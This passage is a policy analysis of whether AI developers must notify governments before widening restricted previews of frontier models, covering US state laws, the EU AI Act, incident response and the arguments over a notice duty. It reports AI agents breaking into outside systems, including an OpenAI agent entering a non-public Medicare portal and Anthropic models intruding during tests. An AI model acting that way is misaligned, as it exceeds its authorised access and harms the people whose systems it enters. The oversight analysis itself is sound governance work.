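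An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that, and none appears to have blocked either law so far. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the NSA's contract for a restricted model forbade the developer to publish anything about it, the contract would override the requirement to publish a transparency report.

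Other states may follow the same pattern. Illinois' SB 315 also starts in January 2027 and adds independent audits to similar reporting duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies ways to check them. This helps explain why neither law requires partner lists, since choosing partners is one of the precautions the states leave to the company.

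### Notice to the European Commission

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify a government about a model, and the duty can arise before anyone outside the company has used it. This duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so any model that meets SB 53's threshold also meets the EU's.

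Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the test or the developer knows that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies plan their computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the test. A developer that sells in Europe might have to notify the Commission months before choosing its first preview partner.

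The notification has to show that the model meets the test. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It doesn't have to describe its release plans, name its customers, or notify again when the customers change. A new version may not need a new notification either, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same company from the same main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

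#### Placing a model on the market

Most of the Act's other duties for these models begin when the developer places the model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model there "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The preamble lists API access as one way to do this, so a model that stays on a server in Virginia can still be on the EU market.

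The EU's definition of placing a model on the market sets no minimum number of customers, so a small preview is probably enough to meet it. A developer that let a single insurer in Munich check the insurer's software with a restricted model would be supplying the model for use, even if it provided the access through free credits. The June expansion of Project Glasswing reached eight European countries. If any of the new partners was in the EU, Mythos Preview was on the market from the day that partner got access.

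The word "first" is as important as "available", because a second German insurer would be another customer for a model already on the market. The Act's duties continue while the model remains on the market, but adding a second customer doesn't trigger a new notification.

It is less clear whether a developer supplies the EU market when it limits a preview to American organisations. If all the users are in the United States, it doesn't. But a bank in New York may let its staff in Frankfurt use the model through the same account. The developer could argue that it supplied the model only in New York, while the Commission could point to the people using it in Germany. The question may matter little in practice for Anthropic, since Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos and is sold publicly worldwide.

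#### The research exemption

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It also excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. A developer could try to claim the first exclusion for a restricted preview by calling its partners testers.

This argument is convincing for a laboratory that a developer hires to attack the model and report weaknesses, but much less so for a telecoms operator that uses the model every day to protect its network, since the operator is getting the service the model exists to provide. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A short trial in which a company uses the model on real code and mainly reports back on how well it works falls between the laboratory's case and the operator's. The Act doesn't say how long such a trial can last before it becomes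 supply.

The exemption for development before a model reaches the market also seems to conflict with the duty to notify the Commission during training. The better reading is that the duty still applies, because Article 52 expressly covers that period and would mean little if a developer could always wait until launch. A company that never intends to offer a model in the EU has a much stronger reason not to notify.

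### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act states its safety duties in general terms. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

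Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the model, the risks they found and why they consider those risks acceptable. They must give this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full report if the developer is acting in good faith and promptly supplies an interim one. Unlike an American transparency report, this report goes straight to a regulator, normally without redactions.

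The Code also requires a signatory to update its report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model's abilities or uses have changed materially. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

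This requirement comes closer than anything in the state laws to a duty to notify before widening access, but it isn't quite one. The developer must complete its own assessment before acting, but the Code's five-day period may let it act before the AI Office has the document. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether the change is large enough to undermine its earlier reasoning.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or other technical access, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't let the Commission approve customers in advance. If it learned of a worrying new partner, it could ask for the full list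 of companies with access and, if the legal conditions were met, order the developer to limit access.

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute requires notice before a developer widens a preview, and the review in the June executive order is voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go well beyond requiring notice. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed it.

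The bill would involve officials before a restricted preview began, if the preview counted as deployment. However, it mainly addresses whether a system is dangerous, rather than who the customers are. The Remote Access Security Act, the export control bill that the House passed in January, is more relevant to a foreign partner because it could let officials require a licence before the partner logged in.

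### Three changes to an imaginary preview

Suppose a large American developer is running a restricted preview with 50 American partners. It has published its transparency report, filed its New York statement, notified the Commission and signed the EU Code. It has no customers in the EU and sells no public version of the model there. It is now considering three changes: admitting 50 more American companies, admitting one foreign telecoms operator, and weakening the safeguards for its existing partners.

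"Unsettled" marks an answer that depends on wording open to more than one reasonable reading. The New York column applies from 1 January 2027.

| Change | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 more American companies | No notice | No notice under the Act as written; DIGIT could add a rule | No notice if all use is in the United States. Unsettled if partners' staff in the EU use the model |
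| One foreign telecoms operator | No notice, whatever its country | No notice under the Act as written; DIGIT could add a rule | Outside the EU: no notice. Inside the EU: Model Report to the AI Office by the time access opens |
| Weaker safeguards for existing partners | No notice to officials. Unsettled whether a new public report is due by the time of the change | No notice to officials. Unsettled whether a new public report is due by the time of the change | Not on the EU market: no notice. On the market: updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, if the change undermines the earlier risk case. Unsettled how large a change must be |

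Because the telecoms operator SK Telecom is South Korean, none of the three laws required Anthropic to tell anyone about the operator's access to Mythos. If SK Telecom had been German and the first EU customer for Mythos, Anthropic would have had to send the AI Office a report on the model, but not on SK Telecom's links to China. A customer's ownership and foreign ties, which were what worried the White House, are irrelevant under all three laws. They fall under export law, which required a licence for foreign users for 18 days in June.

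If the developer in this example had not signed the Code, the fixed deadlines in the last column would not apply, but it would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act once the model was on the EU market. The Commission could ask at any time how the developer had done this, though it would not think to ask unless it knew that something had changed.

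## Responding when access spreads without notice

A developer may discover that more people are using a restricted model than it intended, or than officials knew about. It then has to decide whom to cut off and whom to tell, often before it knows exactly what happened. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a procedure for limiting a model already in use, based on how security teams handle break-ins. The paper is mostly about models that prove dangerous after release, but the procedure also suits a model that works as expected and has reached the wrong people. The procedure works only for models that the developer hosts.

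For a restricted preview, the procedure comes down to six steps:

1. Detect the problem, through monitoring or a report from outside.
2. Establish who had access and what they did with it.
3. Suspend or narrow access.
4. Tell the government and affected partners.
5. Repair whatever let access spread.
6. Restore access once tests show that the repair works.

The steps overlap in practice. O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to alert the government immediately, while still assessing how serious the problem is.

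Much of their advice is about preparation. They advise developers to decide in advance what should trigger a response, who has the authority to act, and what customers can use if they lose the model. They also advise developers to include the right to restrict access in customer contracts. In one hypothetical case, a model begins hijacking other users' requests between 1 and 2 a.m. By 5 a.m. analysts have concluded that there was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader on duty consults the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that such measures need preset thresholds and continuous logging.

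### The intrusion of April 2026

The forum members who got into Mythos Preview on its launch day had been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg reported the intrusion on 21 April. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was investigating, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic gave more detail in an August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In April, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms were using models outside their assigned work. They had been able to do this for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off access the same day. The contractors did not reach the model's weights,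 customer data or the company's core networks.

This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. The dates match, and Bloomberg's source also said the group could use several unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic responded quickly, but the contractors had already had access to Mythos for about 14 days. Noticing them on the second day would have shortened their access by about 12 days, compared with only 90 minutes for an instant response.

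The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. If so, filters that look for dangerous requests had little to detect. To spot such users, a developer has to check who is logged in to the model and whether they are authorized to use it. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, covered security monitoring and ways for outsiders to report problems. But it did not cover the platforms where contractors give feedback on models, where the April incident happened.

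An outside event also prompted Anthropic to investigate after its own models broke into other companies' systems during tests. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found that one incident in January had gone unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These incidents resulted from the models' behaviour and involved no unapproved users.

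It is unclear whether Anthropic told US officials about the April intrusion before Bloomberg reported it.

### Reconstructing what people did

A developer can usually tell from its login records who had access, but it needs stored requests and answers to find out what they did. Anthropic had to reconstruct use on a much larger scale after discovering a separate mistake on its contractor platforms, where the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging for review, so staff had to go back to the raw transcripts.

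Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but the review would have missed any dangerous transcripts that the model failed to mark. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

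The search was possible only because the transcripts still existed. Anthropic now keeps 30 days of records for Mythos, which would cover two weeks of unauthorised use but not an arrangement that went unnoticed all summer. Unauthorised use is harder to investigate when customers have no-storage agreements. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported on a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can flag misuse as it happens, but if it misses something, investigators will probably have little to search later.

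O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a current record of every organisation that uses a model, how it connects, whether it holds a full copy, and where the model runs. The record should include cloud companies and firms that build products on the model, since they may have users the developer has never dealt with.

### Narrowing access without a shutdown

The developer can restrict access without disconnecting everyone. It can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove some of the model's abilities, or forbid certain uses. It can also keep an allowlist of customers who stay connected when it cuts off the rest. A power company repairing a serious flaw, for example, might stay on the list or move to an older model while the developer investigates.

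Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older preview version. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

An allowlist is safe only if intruders can't get into the accounts on it. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping trusted customers connected but shuts its model down completely because attackers could take over those customers' accounts. They also note that security teams sometimes leave intruders connected for a while to learn who they are and what they want. This is risky with a model that can write exploits, and the developer would need a strong reason to do it.

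### How quickly governments find out

OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. Documents tabled in parliament show in unusual detail how the news travelled, although the incident did not involve anyone gaining access to a restricted model. The agent, which lacked the safeguards that public models have, was researching medical spending for an internal test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public.

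The table follows the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so the first delay came from slow detection. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the next month of delay to "validating and investigating the facts". This is a weak excuse, because OpenAI could have given an early warning and corrected it later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the breach, according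 to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

In the email, OpenAI described what the agent had read, said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent the email to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed it about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

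A phone call to the agency's head of cybersecurity would probably have saved several days. The government's own systems also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

#### The October security test

Anthropic reported a faster response in October, when a security start-up named Cathedral got into some of its sales, personnel and IT systems through a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages about advanced models, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims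 it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reported that Anthropic also informed federal officials, but it is unclear how soon. Officials may have heard from the testers first. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral's own report circulated in the government, and three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with the start-up.

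Anthropic thought the report exaggerated the risk to national security and accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, who had criticised the June export order, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. A developer that expects such a dispute has a selfish reason to call officials early, since they may otherwise hear someone else's account first.

### Repair and restoration

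Blocking an intruder's account stops that intruder, but another may get in the same way until the developer fixes the underlying weakness. After the October test, Anthropic disconnected the affected business services and reconnected them only after their suppliers confirmed the fixes.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing a withdrawn model extensively before it returns, preferably with outside help, and setting an extremely high bar for its return if it has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. A developer whose only problem is an unapproved user can usually move faster, because it doesn't need to retrain the model and can restore partners' access one at a time as it confirms who they are.

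The developer still needs to find out why its earlier checks failed. Anthropic reviewed its contractor platforms and, as a result, raised its February assessment of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low". Contracts that promise customers the model will almost always be available can hinder a careful review. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

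### Intruders, partners and the developer's own decisions

The right response depends on how access spread. An intruder may have broken in, an approved partner may have shared its access, or the developer may have admitted another organisation without notifying officials.

| | An intruder gets in | A partner passes access on | The developer admits someone officials had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
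| Likely sign | Unfamiliar logins, or a tip from outside | New users or locations on a partner's account | An account missing from the list officials reviewed |
| Who can name the users | Perhaps nobody at first | The partner | The developer and its new partner |
| First action | Cut off the intruder | Restrict the partner to known users | Tell officials, and pause access if the risk is unclear |
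| Main repair | Close the weakness and replace logins | Enforce or rewrite the contract | Fix the approval process |

The categories can overlap. The people in the April incident worked for firms that Anthropic had hired, but they did not have permission to use Mythos.

When a partner gives others access to the model, the developer should first check whether the contract allows it, as OpenAI's does for some security companies. If the partner has broken the contract, the developer should ask it for the names of the extra users, but does not need to act against other partners. The developer should check the partner's answer against the login records, because the partner has an incentive to understate the problem.

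Monitoring for misuse is unlikely to reveal an organisation that the developer itself admitted without telling officials, because the account is genuine, the users have permission, and they may be doing the defensive work the programme exists for. The developer can find the discrepancy only by comparing its current partners with the list it gave officials. The new partner may have done nothing wrong, so treating it as an intruder would be unfair. Anthropic nevertheless had to revoke the access of SK Telecom, a partner in this position.

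### An unreviewed partner, hour by hour

Suppose a developer runs a preview for 120 organisations, and officials have reviewed the full list. The developer has promised to show officials the name of any new organisation before opening an account for it. The promise is voluntary, and state-law deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents don't apply because no such incident has occurred.

- Tuesday, 9:00. A daily check compares active accounts with the reviewed list and finds 123 organisations.
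- 9:20. An analyst discovers that one of the three extra names is a listed bank that has changed its name. The other two really are new. One is an American maker of hospital software that joined 12 days ago, and the other is a foreign port operator that joined 9 days ago. The analyst blocks new accounts and makes sure the system keeps both organisations' records, which it would otherwise start deleting in 18 days.
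- 9:40. The manager on duty, whom the response plan authorises to act alone, suspends the port operator. The hospital software company is in the middle of testing a patch, so the manager lets five of its engineers continue and suspends its other users.
- 10:00. The manager phones a government contact named in the plan, gives both names and explains what the developer doesn't yet know. A short email follows. The manager then calls the two partners and tells them that the mistake was the developer's.
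- 11:30. Login records show 14 users at the hospital software company and 30 on the port operator's account. Four of the 30 work for an IT contractor in another country, so the port operator has passed access on as well. The manager phones the official again.
- 14:00. Reviewers have gone through 5,200 requests from the two organisations. The filters had flagged 41, and 38 of these concern the organisations' own software. The other three ask for exploits against crane controls made by another manufacturer. The port operator says it owns the cranes, but the reviewers have no proof yet and record the requests as unexplained.
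- 16:00. The developer sends officials a written report, with the three requests attached.
- 17:30. Officials accept the hospital software company. They ask the developer to keep the port operator suspended while they look into its owners. They have no legal power to insist, but the developer agrees.
- Wednesday, 10:00. The developer finds that a salesperson had opened both accounts from a draft list that a colleague had mislabelled as approved. Engineers change the account system so that it rejects any organisation without a recorded review date, and test the change with a made-up company. The hospital software company then gets its full access back.

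The manager could call officials after an hour because the developer had kept both lists up to date. In the dispute over Mythos, by contrast, White House officials said they had waited days for names.

The table shows which records would answer the official's likely questions, and when the developer in this example could do so.

| Question | Record | Answer ready |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations did we not review? | Dated copy of the reviewed list, and the list of active accounts | 9:20 |
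| When did they get access, and do they still have it? | Account history | 9:40 |
| Which version did they use, and with what safeguards? | Log of each account's model version and filter settings | 10:00 |
| How many people used it, and from where? | User list and login records | 11:30 |
| What did they do with it? | Stored requests, answers and filter alerts | 14:00, apart from three requests |
| Who let them in, and why? | Approval record with a staff member's name | Wednesday, 10:00 |
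| Who owns them? | Ownership documents from the application | Incomplete on Wednesday |

None of these records shows what the port operator did with the model's answers. If its IT contractor saved an exploit on a laptop, suspending the account would not remove it. The developer could ask both companies to delete their copies and confirm this in writing, but officials would have to judge how much to trust their replies.

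## Arguments for and against a duty to notify before access widens

No law required Anthropic to give US officials the names of the 50 or so extra organisations it admitted to Mythos. The case for such a law rests on four claims: the wrong users could do serious harm with a model like Mythos, a government knows things about prospective users that a company doesn't, nobody can fully undo access once it has begun, and giving notice is a small burden. Critics dispute all four and also worry about what officials would do with the names.

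Few people have argued about whether developers should have to notify governments before widening access to a model. The public debate in 2026 was mostly about whether officials should test a model before its release, so many of the arguments need some adjustment to apply to adding users to a model already in use.

### Harm in the wrong hands

Mowshowitz writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, an issue of an AI newsletter, that defenders need a better model than attackers have. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Each new partner slightly raises the risk that defenders lose their advantage, because a dishonest employee or a stolen password could give an attacker access to the model.

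Opponents answer that attackers will soon have similar models anyway. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) puts other leading models no more than a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year behind. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, makes the same point in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, citing tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the British institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Mozilla had early access to Mythos and benefited from it.

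But a few months is what a restricted preview is supposed to provide. Krikorian accepts that slowing attackers down is worth something, but insists that "friction is not safety". Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for the defenders of major software.

The objection does show that a notice duty should expire. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* puts China's leading models, most of which anyone can download, six to ten months behind American ones. On that estimate, a duty attached to Mythos Preview in April 2026 would stop being useful between October 2026 and February 2027, because an attacker without access to the preview could then download a model about as good.

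### What a government knows about users

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, acknowledges that the US government has classified intelligence that no private company can replicate. A developer can read a customer's annual report and look up its owners, but it can't easily discover that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the customer's system administrators.

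But officials may lack the skills to use this advantage, and their suspicions may be wrong. The Economist reported that senior staff were leaving the Office of the National Cyber Director and that the Commerce Department had little technical expertise of its own. Officials also published no evidence for their claim about SK Telecom's ties to China, so outsiders cannot judge whether their intelligence was reliable.

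The shortage of AI expertise matters less for checking companies than for testing models, because finding out whether a telecoms company is compromised takes knowledge of the company and little knowledge of how language models work. Secret evidence is a bigger problem, because the developer can only trust it or ignore it.

The names of a developer's partner companies also have to reach the agencies that hold intelligence on them. Rosen and Covino argue in *After Mythos* that programmes like Project Glasswing give defenders an advantage only if agencies share information well enough for flaws to be patched in time. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to collect information on AI risks and pass it to the agencies that defend networks. Without such an office, a developer could send its list to one agency while another had intelligence on a suspicious partner.

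### Whether anyone can undo access

A developer that hosts its model can disconnect a customer in minutes, so notifying the government after access widens might seem good enough. Anthropic disconnected SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which summarises Wired's reporting.

A partner keeps what the model has already produced after the developer closes its account. Suppose a partner uses the model for a week, finds 20 serious flaws in other companies' products and then loses access. Serious flaws found in Anthropic's scan of open-source software took two weeks on average to patch. At that pace, even if the developer checked its records and reported all 20 flaws the same day, the former partner could exploit many of them for another two weeks.

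A rival can also train its own model on the answers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. This supports the claim that outputs can do lasting damage, but it is a poor argument for notice, because a notice duty only helps with organisations that apply openly, and none of those accounts would have appeared on a list of partners under Alibaba's name.

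### What notice costs

Sending officials a list takes almost no effort, and Anthropic had already sent one with 111 names, but waiting for a reply costs money. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, support federal review but call a 90-day window before release "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later joined OpenAI, told The Economist that every week of delay hurts because developers tend to recover the cost of training a model in its first few months on sale.

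Those burdens come from holding back a whole model. A duty to notify before adding partners would delay access only for the new ones and let existing customers keep theirs, so it should be much less burdensome. It would become burdensome if a developer had to give notice for every new employee at every partner, or if each small batch of names started a new waiting period.

The list is also sensitive. Knowing which organisations have access to Mythos would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal an account. A government office that collects such lists from every developer would be an attractive target, and the more agencies receive copies, the greater the risk.

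### Why not rely on promises

Developers could promise to give notice even if no law required it, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain why some might not keep that promise. Officials react to what they hear about, and whatever a company conceals stays unregulated, a problem the researchers call "governance by streetlight". So a developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell an administration that could shut the model down in response.

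A developer is also tempted to stay silent about a partner that might give officials minor concerns, because they may object to the whole expansion if it reports the partner and may never notice if it doesn't. A legal duty to notify makes silence risky for every developer, including the less scrupulous ones. But developers would still be tempted to describe a partner as favourably as possible, particularly if they couldn't predict how officials would react.

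### Who supports a legal duty

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees the same day. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a powerful emergency authority attached.

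Like the California and New York laws, the bill would require a developer to publish a report when it gives any outside company a new model for ordinary use. The bill adds a rule for previews that must stay confidential for security reasons. The developer could delay publishing the report but would have to send it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time access began. That rule might have covered the weeks when partners were using Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it.

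The report would not name customers. A developer would have to file another one after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that quadrupling the number of partners qualifies. The bill's examples are new features, new ways to retrain a model and the release of its weights, so that argument would probably fail unless the Commerce Department included such an increase in the criteria it must write under the bill.

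The emergency authority would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the restriction could apply to particular people or uses. The bill limits this power in several ways:

- The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary thinks there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
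- The developer can apply for a hearing within 10 days and must get a decision within 30 days of applying. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.
- Courts can review a final order but generally can't stop a provisional one.

Under these rules the Secretary could have cut off one telecoms company without affecting every foreign user of two models. But a suspicion about one customer probably would not amount to an imminent catastrophe.

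OpenAI's proposal would also require the most capable models to go through an evaluation at CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would apply only to public release, so a developer could offer a restricted preview without an evaluation.

Anthropic, which surprised officials with 50 new partners, wants the government to have more power than a duty to notify would give it. The Economist reported that Anthropic is the only one of the three main American developers to favour a government veto over releases, while Google prefers an industry-funded body.

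Some of Trump's allies would also go beyond notice. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do. In May the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the President to make testing mandatory. Neither proposal is mainly about customers. Two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Officials could use that power after a developer widened access, but only if they knew access had widened.

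### How notice can become approval

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in August that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He was criticising the confidential review framework, but his complaint applies equally well to requiring developers to submit the names of their partners. Even if the law let a developer go ahead over an official's objection, the developer could still drop the partner because of what happened to Anthropic in June.

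In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Londoño (2026), who opposes formal licensing, argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the arrangement might be even worse than licensing, because a licensing agency has to give reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately.

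According to The Economist, which cited The Information, Lutnick phoned Altman in the summer of 2026 and warned him against releasing GPT-5.6 without prior approval. OpenAI waited, although it had no legal duty to do so.

The charge is less clearly a reason to reject a notice law. Officials pressured both companies without such a law, through export controls and the threat of them, and they would still have those powers if Congress never passed one. Frazier and Rozenshtein made a similar argument in May, after Trump called off the first signing of the executive order. They wrote that without a formal process, officials would continue to get access through back channels with no stable rules. But a duty to report every partner would give officials many more chances to object.

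The effect of a duty to notify depends largely on what happens after officials object. A law could require them to give their reasons in writing, let the developer proceed after a fixed date, and let it challenge any punishment. The Center for American Progress, on the left, and Londoño, on the libertarian right, both want Congress to set the rules. The Center also wants court review of any restriction and perhaps a congressional override.

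An independent regulator would be another safeguard, but a Supreme Court ruling in the summer of 2026 made one harder to create. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that the President can dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies, except at the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz argued that the ruling made it much harder to keep AI regulation out of party politics. Ball proposes instead that elected officials decide how safe is safe enough and that private technical bodies, under government supervision, work out how to measure it.

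### Favouritism and the government's own needs

In a June post, Altman accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quoted the post and John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. Coleman complained that nobody knew how officials chose the companies or why they excluded everyone else. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* noted that organisations also could not apply to join OpenAI's early partners for GPT-5.6.

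The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported such a case. A source told Reuters that many of the companies approved for Mythos 5 were already in Glasswing, which suggests that officials mostly worked from Anthropic's choices. But without a published list, voters could not tell if favouritism occurred.

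A government that uses a model also has a selfish reason to oppose wider access, since it shares the developer's computing power with other users. In April some officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more partners without slowing the government's own work. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect such conflicts to become more serious if chips are still scarce when the military comes to depend on AI. A notice law could therefore allow objections only on security grounds and leave disputes over computing power to the government's contract with the developer.

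Developers can also favour some partners over others. SK Telecom was an investor in Anthropic, and outsiders cannot know whether this helped it get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that early access is also commercially valuable to developers, since a close relationship with the government can win them contracts. Because each company negotiates alone, officials can more easily pressure the one with the least leverage. RUSI recommends publishing criteria for trusted partners. This would restrain both officials and developers, whereas removing officials from the process would restrain only the officials.

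### Delay and the allies

Krikorian objected to the June order mainly because it took a useful tool away from the people who repair software. Krikorian also thought the real shortage was of people to sort and fix flaws, since maintainers had patched only about 6% of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed by late May.

That figure also weakens the case against a short delay. If maintainers already have some 1,500 reports waiting, they lose very little when another organisation that would search the same projects gets access a week later. The delay matters more for a bank or software company that would use the model to find and fix flaws in its own code.

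Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the longer American companies went without a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up. If the American lead is six to ten months, a single one-week wait before adding new partners would use up 2% to 4% of it and barely affect the race, but an approval process with no deadline could use up much of the lead.

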